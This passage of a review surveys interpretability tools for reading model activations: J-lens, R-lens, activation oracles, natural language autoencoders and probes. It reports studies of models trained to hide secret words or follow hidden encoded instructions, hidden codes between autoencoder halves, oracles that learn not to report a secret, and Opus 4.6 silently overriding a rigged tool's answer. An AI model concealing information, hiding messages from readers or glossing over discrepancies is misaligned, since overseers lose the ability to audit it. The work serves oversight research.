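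If the model uses a concept in its reasoning, swapping that concept for another should also change its answers to more than one kind of question. In some prompts, swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was weak in the readout, so the model may have been using a direction that the lens missed.

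### The claim of a readable workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also claim that a small set of concepts the model can put into words carries its deliberate reasoning, while most other processing runs outside this set. They call the readable part the J-space. It consists of all vectors made by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has meaningful content from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they explain at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions would.

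The limit of 25 can correspond to fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several related words can stand for one idea. When the model processed a long list of unrelated words, the readouts at any point included only about six of the words so far. With a list of animals, the readouts soon included nearly every animal on the list, even those the model hadn't reached yet. The model evidently represented the category rather than each word separately.

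The best evidence for a division between two kinds of processing comes from comparing tasks that need the same information. The researchers gave the model eight passages without naming the language they were in. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readouts during both tasks, but the model depended on that copy of the information only when naming an author.

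They also deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice exam questions barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it did not have to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

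The division is less clear than these examples suggest. Translation and summarising also got much worse, and it isn't obvious that they are more deliberate than a multiple-choice exam. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need it, but that would make the claim that automatic processing runs outside the J-space true by definition.

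The researchers take the word "workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Commenting on the work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe close similarities to the human workspace and discuss the limits of those similarities.

### Replications and doubts

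Nanda thinks there is overwhelming evidence for some kind of working memory inside these models, but he is less sure of the detailed account of its structure. He thinks the J-lens is a noisy approximation that will miss concepts and sometimes show misleading ones, and he would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. Using the lens, they could find and change English concepts behind answers in other languages, and read the intended word behind a typo. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because they made mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable than the original model.

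On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that the pairs of concepts were too closely related. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Replacing France with China would then also push Paris towards Beijing, even if the model had never used France as a step. He thinks the timing results count against this explanation for Claude. But Claude's weights are not public, and his replication doesn't rule it out for Qwen.

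*J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a failed replication on two small versions of GPT-2. The logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. The post scored the lenses on how well they predicted the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst on that test. But the J-lens did no better on tokens up to five positions ahead. That is more of a problem, because its average includes later positions. Still, these models are far smaller than Claude, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the post did not test for unspoken intermediate steps. It also warns that a lens can score well just by listing commas and other common tokens.

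In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader describes testing whether the lens tells an investigator more than the text does. The reader used the lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand.

### Corrections for the early layers

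Gurnee and colleagues could make little sense of the J-lens's output in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. *R-Lens*, a later post, argues that the lens was failing there, not that those layers contained nothing to read in this way. To calculate a Jacobian, software works backwards from the end of the model, combining the effects of each layer in turn, and errors can build up along the way.

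The R-lens changes this backward calculation but not the model. For example, each layer divides its input by a number that depends on the input's size. A small change to the vector changes that divisor slightly, but the R-lens treats the divisor as a constant. It simplifies some other non-linear steps in a similar way, then averages and reads out words as the J-lens does.

In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, and the J-lens never placed it in the top thousand. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On 30 two-step questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the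 intermediate concept usually lowered accuracy more than deleting the J-lens direction did, so the extra words the R-lens found weren't just noise.

The early layers therefore looked empty at least partly because of a fault in the J-lens. Claude's processing may still change partway through the model. Gurnee and colleagues fed it blends of two countries' input vectors and, without using the lens, measured which country the vectors at each layer resembled. As the blend changed, the vectors in early layers shifted gradually from one country to the other, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, they switched abruptly. Words may be readable before that point even if the model hasn't yet settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous input.

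In a preliminary October note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a further improvement, the J++ lens. The original average gives every token position equal weight, although some positions have very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activation vectors into clusters of similar ones, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens's changes and filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still a single table per layer, and in the researchers' tests it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. The filter makes the word lists easier to read, but it could also remove a word in the rare case where it is meaningful.

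### Concepts without a single token

All these lenses can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows it as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader might guess the rest from context, but could also mistake "black" for the colour.

The words the lens can show therefore depend partly on how the model's designers split text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and his colleagues found such tokens in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry whose genre was still unclear. When they steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and wordplay less often. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states, which the lens can't show because no single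 token expresses them.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages in which that word would naturally come next and averaged the model's vectors at the end of those passages. They then adjusted for what the averages had in common, which gave them a direction for each word, however many tokens it took. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The J-lens found fewer intermediate concepts as their names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens only covers words chosen in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

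Even with a complete dictionary, a list of words would leave out how the concepts relate. A readout of "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. Methods that turn a vector into whole sentences are meant to recover such relations, but they take more computation and are more likely to add details that the vector doesn't contain.

A missing word also does not show that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages whose lines were all about the same length. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty token positions, and the same replacement changed the answer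 from 46 to 65.

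## Translating an activation vector into sentences

Several methods insert an activation vector into a language model, which then writes sentences about what the vector contains. But a fluent model will write something plausible whether or not it can read the vector.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the model that produced the vector also writes the text. Suppose a model has read a passage about the Eiffel Tower, and a researcher wants to know what the vector at "Tower" contains. The researcher runs the model on a new prompt, such as "The city where X stands is", and replaces its activations at X with a copy of the vector. If the vector represents the Eiffel Tower, the model should continue with "Paris". The logit lens is a special case that skips the new prompt and takes the vector straight to the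 final scoring step.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They inserted each vector into every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in turn and counted a success if any of the 32 resulting answers was right. Even so, the success rate averaged only 38 percent. When they inserted the vector into a single layer, the rate was between 4 and 22 percent, depending on the kind of fact.

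### Training a model to answer questions

A model could learn to read activations better from examples, but each example needs a correct answer, and nobody knows in general what a vector contains. In LatentQA (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt got around this by planting the answer. They gave a chatbot a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The hidden instruction supplied the right answer, even when the recorded activations came only from the conversation that followed it. (Steinhardt had been on the optimistic side of the 2013 argument with Yudkowsky.)

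Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, from seven existing collections of labelled text. They also trained the model to take the vectors from a few consecutive tokens and predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task can use any text and needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answers.

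They called the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each vector. Early in the oracle's processing, software changes the activation h at each question mark to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector from the model under study. The added part has the direction of v and the length of h, so vectors of very different sizes all arrive in a range the oracle can handle.

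The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one test, each model helps the user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before the secret word was added. It named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. With models that followed instructions hidden in encoded text, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

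Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between two models' activations on the same harmless prompt, where one model had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle identified the subject of the advice about as well as a method designed for such comparisons. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, they did worse than a cruder method, which starts a sentence like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

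### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can learn only from questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed this requirement by scoring a description on whether another model can rebuild the vector from it.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the rescaled vector replaces that token's row of numbers. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It processes the verbalizer's description, and a learned linear map turns its activations at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

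Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a vector from a middle layer as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write short notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these notes from the vector at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the notes. Claude had seen only the texts, so its notes were informed guesses about the vectors.

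In the main training, the pair tries to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstructor's version. The reconstructor can improve by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer can't, because its output is text, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same vector, the reconstructor's error determines the score of each, and training makes the better ones more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the third becomes more likely, the first less likely, and the second stays about the same. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

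The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the vectors. If the vectors' squared distance from their average is typically 0.5, and the reconstructor's squared error is typically 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took much more training than the last.

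The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing one layer of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts in full.

### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

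A score of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the variance is missing. Variance measures how large a component of the vector is, which can be very different from how much it matters. In Gurnee and colleagues' swapping experiments, for instance, a small part of a concept's direction produced most of the effect. The missing 30 percent of a vector could easily contain an intermediate step or a plan. The score is also an average over many vectors, so the score for any particular one may be much lower.

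A score of 0.7 also does not mean that the text contains 70 percent of the vector's information. By the same arithmetic as for prompts, 500 tokens at 17 bits each hold at most 8,500 bits, while a vector of 10,000 numbers can hold 160,000. The reconstructor has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about typical vectors.

A description can be true and useful without raising the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely vectors, which point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But right and left average to zero, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess or raise the verbalizer's score.

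### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, because the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model was fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, not English.

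Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched for language names in the descriptions from five such transcripts, whose answers were in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

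The researchers suspected that the model had learned from faulty examples, in which somebody had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on those would benefit from detecting faint signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is good evidence for the readings, since the faulty data existed independently of them. A careful engineer might have suspected mismatched translations from the answers alone, so the case doesn't prove that the autoencoder was necessary. But the readings did suggest where to look, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led to the same idea. They also point out that an oracle asked whether the user is Russian could guess yes, whereas the verbalizer raised the possibility unprompted.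 They have since used such descriptions to look for hidden objectives and for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They have also steered models by editing the descriptions.

### True themes and false details

Readers can check many of the statements in the descriptions against the original text, and a lot of them are false. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows a description of a prompt for a rhyme about a rabbit. The description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

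Lek and colleagues tested the descriptions produced by the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked whether the source text supported them. Another judge saw only the description and had to answer questions about things such as the text's topic, tense or language, and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

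| Model under study | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The first column probably overstates how much is false, because a correct statement about what the model expects to come next would also count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it. But many of the claims are wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The description was right that the passage was about somebody's real name, and two of the invented names sound a little like Grizzell.

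Such a description is useless for learning the man's name but quite good for learning the passage's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. For instance, when the text was about Korean historical records, the description included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

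The researchers also described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

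The token at which a claim appears in a description can also matter. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict as it answered, rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing influences through the network gave evidence that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mostly on that result.

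Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulation stayed about the same during training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that confabulation increased as the reconstructions improved. The two teams used different models and judges, so both may be right about their own cases. The warm start may be part of the cause, since the instructions invited Claude to quote specific examples from the text. A verbalizer that has learned to include quotations but can't recover the exact words from the vector has to make them up.

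Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reconstructor's task. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the vector with random noise added, and must use the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "horizontal" is now enough to identify "right", so the verbalizer gets credit for it. For Gemma-3-12B, 61 percent of claims were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 78 percent when the same team used the original method. The two methods' descriptions were about equally useful for answering questions.

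### Hidden codes

Since the training rewards only reconstruction, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording or order, but the reconstruction score dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Condensing a description into two or three sentences reduced the score much more, as expected when information is lost.

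The test can't catch every kind of code. Suppose the verbalizer and reconstructor had learned to use "mirror" as a signal for something unrelated to mirrors. A French translation would turn it into "miroir", which the reconstructor could still recognise. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial networks, where he knew exactly which facts each vector contained. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. When he replaced it with a reconstructor that hadn't trained alongside the verbalizer, the coded statements lost most of their effect, while the true ones kept theirs.

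Dingeto also tested Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with a false alternative, such as a different name. The reconstruction got detectably worse in only about 2 percent of cases. He warns that this is a lower bound, because his test often missed information he knew the vector contained. Still, the reconstructions stayed about as accurate when he paraphrased the descriptions and got much worse when he hid the content words, so reconstruction quality seems to depend mostly on the gist. A probe also recovered specific facts from the vectors much less accurately than the gist. Many details may therefore be missing from the vectors, in which case a verbalizer could get them right only by luck.

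An autoencoder can score high without producing plausible descriptions. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, warm-started an autoencoder on implausible statements. It reconstructed vectors nearly as well as normal autoencoders did, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The descriptions from a normal autoencoder must therefore make sense largely because of the warm start, that is, because of Claude's guesses.

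Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the right vector, and a false description can do that. At a party, "the man drinking a martini" may direct everyone to the right guest even if his glass contains water. They are right about what the score can prove. That doesn't make the readings worthless, but the evidence that they are true has to come from the other tests, the Russian case and the questions about source texts.

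Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read, then checking the descriptions against the probe. After this training, a probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, could distinguish true claims about those facts from false ones much more reliably. The method requires retraining the model and works only for facts chosen in advance.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

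The verbalizer or oracle is itself a language model and has extensive knowledge of the world. Given a vector that encodes a country's name, it may supply the country's currency from that knowledge, even if the model under study had never worked out the currency. Li and colleagues tested how serious this problem is.

Llama answered 64 percent of factual questions of six kinds correctly when it had the original text but no activations, the same score as a LatentQA model reading the activations. An ordinary Llama using text reconstructed from the activations did as well as the LatentQA model or better on four of the six kinds. High scores on such questions therefore can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

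Next, they trained a model on biographies of invented people and asked a LatentQA reader that had not been trained on them about the model's activations. When the invented facts fitted the names, so that a person with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain, the reader got the country right 72 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when both the names and the facts were made up. They also trained a reader on the biographies and used it on a model that had not been trained on them. The reader named the favourite food given in the biographies 45 percent of the time, although that information was not in the model.

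The last experiment shows that a reader may report its own knowledge as the model's. The failures on shuffled and made-up facts are harder to interpret, because the vectors may have contained little of the relevant information. In a related test, a simple probe trained on the same activations also did poorly, scoring 18 to 38 percent depending on the question.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their oracles, which had never seen the invented people either. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it, and it reached 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word game is better evidence against the objection. The word isn't in the prompt and could be any of 20, so an oracle without access to the activations could be right at most one time in 20. Oracles do much better than that, so they must be reading something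 from the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that autoencoders also have some protection against the verbalizer adding its own conclusions, because it sees a single vector instead of the whole text and has no question to suggest an answer. They accept that this could still happen. For example, a verbalizer given a vector that encodes "sushi" could write about Japan even if the vector doesn't encode Japan.

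### Vague answers, false confidence and blind spots

Secret-keeping models are unusual because they have been trained intensively on one thing. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the oracles on an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, as it reasoned through problems. About half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, for example, that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but absurd. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first day.

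To test whether the oracle could do more than recover nearby words, the researchers removed a crucial fact from each problem and made the model write the same neutral phrases it had written for the complete version. The phrases were therefore identical whether or not the model had the fact it needed. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. When asked which number the model was about to give as the answer to a sum, the oracle repeated a few numbers, usually 10 or 12, regardless of the sum.

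The oracle did better at some other tasks. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before any change was visible in the model's writing. It also chose the right reason for a change in the model's reasoning from four options 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model given only the text, though the test had just 15 questions. The researchers remain optimistic about the approach and attribute its weak results to the training, which included little reasoning and never taught the oracles to answer "I don't know".

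Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Asking the oracle how confident it was turned out to be useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle said 100 percent practically every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. Giving the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and comparing the probability it assigned to each worked best of all, and it also made the answers more accurate:

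| Model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

When the oracles answered in free text, their wrong answers were mostly generic words like "secret" or "password", which displaced the right one. The oracles had evidently extracted more information from the activations than their answers contained. Someone looking for an unknown problem has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest starting with the answers that recur most often and checking them by hand.

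Training an oracle on the model one wants to inspect can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) showed this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using models trained to give hints about a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. Probes could still find the word inside these last oracles, so they had received the information but learned not to report it. A likely reason is that the word was present in all the training activations but was never the answer to a question, so ignoring it was never penalized. This is worrying for audits, because a hidden objective might also be present in everything a model does. An investigator could also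 use an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model and check whether the two disagree.

### Predicting what a model would do

Even an accurate description may not explain behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which models had done something unexpected, then edited the prompts to see what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

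They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It had the transcript and, in some conditions, could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but they misled it about as often. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

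## Telling what a network uses from what it merely contains

An accurate description of a network's activations may not explain its behaviour, partly because much of the information in an activation vector has no effect on what the network does next. Probes can detect that information, but researchers need interventions to find out which of it the network uses.

### Probes and what they prove

A probe learns to predict a property of the input from an activation vector, and the simplest kind is linear:

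p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation vector, A is a table with one row for each label, and b adds a constant to each label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the probe classifies words as nouns or verbs. If the "noun" row is (1, 0), the "verb" row is (−1, 2) and b is zero, the scores are 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training the probe on labelled examples adjusts A and b but doesn't change the network.

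If the probe does well on new examples, the property can be recovered from the vector. But a powerful probe may have learned much of the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on made-up tasks whose answers could not be in the network.

Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category. "Cat" might always be category 17 and "ran" always category 3. These categories played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its category. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

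| Probe | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless categories, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

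The random categories are not a perfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but gets a single category in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so it is not much like the real task. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a standard baseline.

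Researchers now tend to design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position, so that only position can still predict them. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

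The input can also make a probe's score overstate or understate how well the network represents something. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then gave them a different kind of data. The probe's score for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe had recovered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78 percent, of the available range before the change and 82 percent after it, so the lower score was not evidence that the network represented the quantity less well. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent and found that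 the input text alone largely explained some of them.

Controls like these make it more likely that the information comes from the network rather than from the probe or the prompt. They don't show whether the network uses that information, because even a perfectly selective probe only measures a correlation.

### What philosophers ask for

Philosophers usually require a state to do more than carry information before they count it as representing something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for representation and a test for each. For example, when a language model has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" or "wave", the right choice depends on whether the subject is singular.

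For a network to use a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, its activations must first carry information about that property. They do if a probe can predict the property from them. This is a fact about all the vectors the model produces across many sentences, since a single vector can be interpreted only with a probe trained on the others.

The model must also use the information. To test this, a researcher edits the vector so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural but can still read other information, such as sentence structure, about as well as before. If the model was using the information, its answer should get worse specifically in number, say from 99 percent "waves" to an even split between "waves" and "wave". A switch to 99 percent "waved" wouldn't count, because the edit would evidently have disturbed the tense.

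Harding's last condition is that the activations can misrepresent the input. Suppose the model wrongly picks "wave" because its activations mark a singular subject as plural, perhaps because it confused the subject with "children". Editing the vector so that probes classify the subject as singular should then correct the answer. If the model picked "wave" for some other reason, the edit won't help.

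*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also avoids Harding's approach of defining representation relative to a particular task. The third condition is still a good test, whether or not it belongs in the definition, because a clumsy edit will rarely repair a wrong answer, though it can easily break a right one.

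*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several disciplines, also notes that a state may be in a readable format but have no way to influence the parts of the system that would read it. When a transformer reads a prompt, for example, the last layer's vector at each token is used only to predict the next token. The model discards this prediction at every token except the final one, because the prompt already contains the next token. The last-layer vectors at those earlier tokens therefore can't affect the answer, even if a probe can find a lot of information in them.

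Showing that a network represents a belief takes more than showing that it represents grammar. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each to a reasonable degree. Someone who claims to have found a direction that marks sentences as true might test it on "Umbrellas help keep people dry".

Accuracy requires a direction in the network's activations to mark "Umbrellas help keep people dry" and other plain facts as true. Coherence requires it to mark "Umbrellas don't help keep people dry" as false and to mark a paraphrase the same way as the original. Uniformity means the same direction works for sentences about cities or arithmetic. To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If it normally chooses the umbrella,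 but chooses the newspaper after someone shifts its activations for the umbrella sentence towards "false", it was probably relying on the belief.

Judging probes by accuracy alone has already misled people. Earlier researchers had built probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data. Many properties do, such as being both true and easy to check online.

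Use is the hardest of the four to test. If an edit makes a plural subject look singular, we know that "are" should become "is". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect. True beliefs are as helpful for deceiving someone as for informing them, so we can't say how editing a belief should change a model's behavior unless we know what the model is doing.

### Patching and steering

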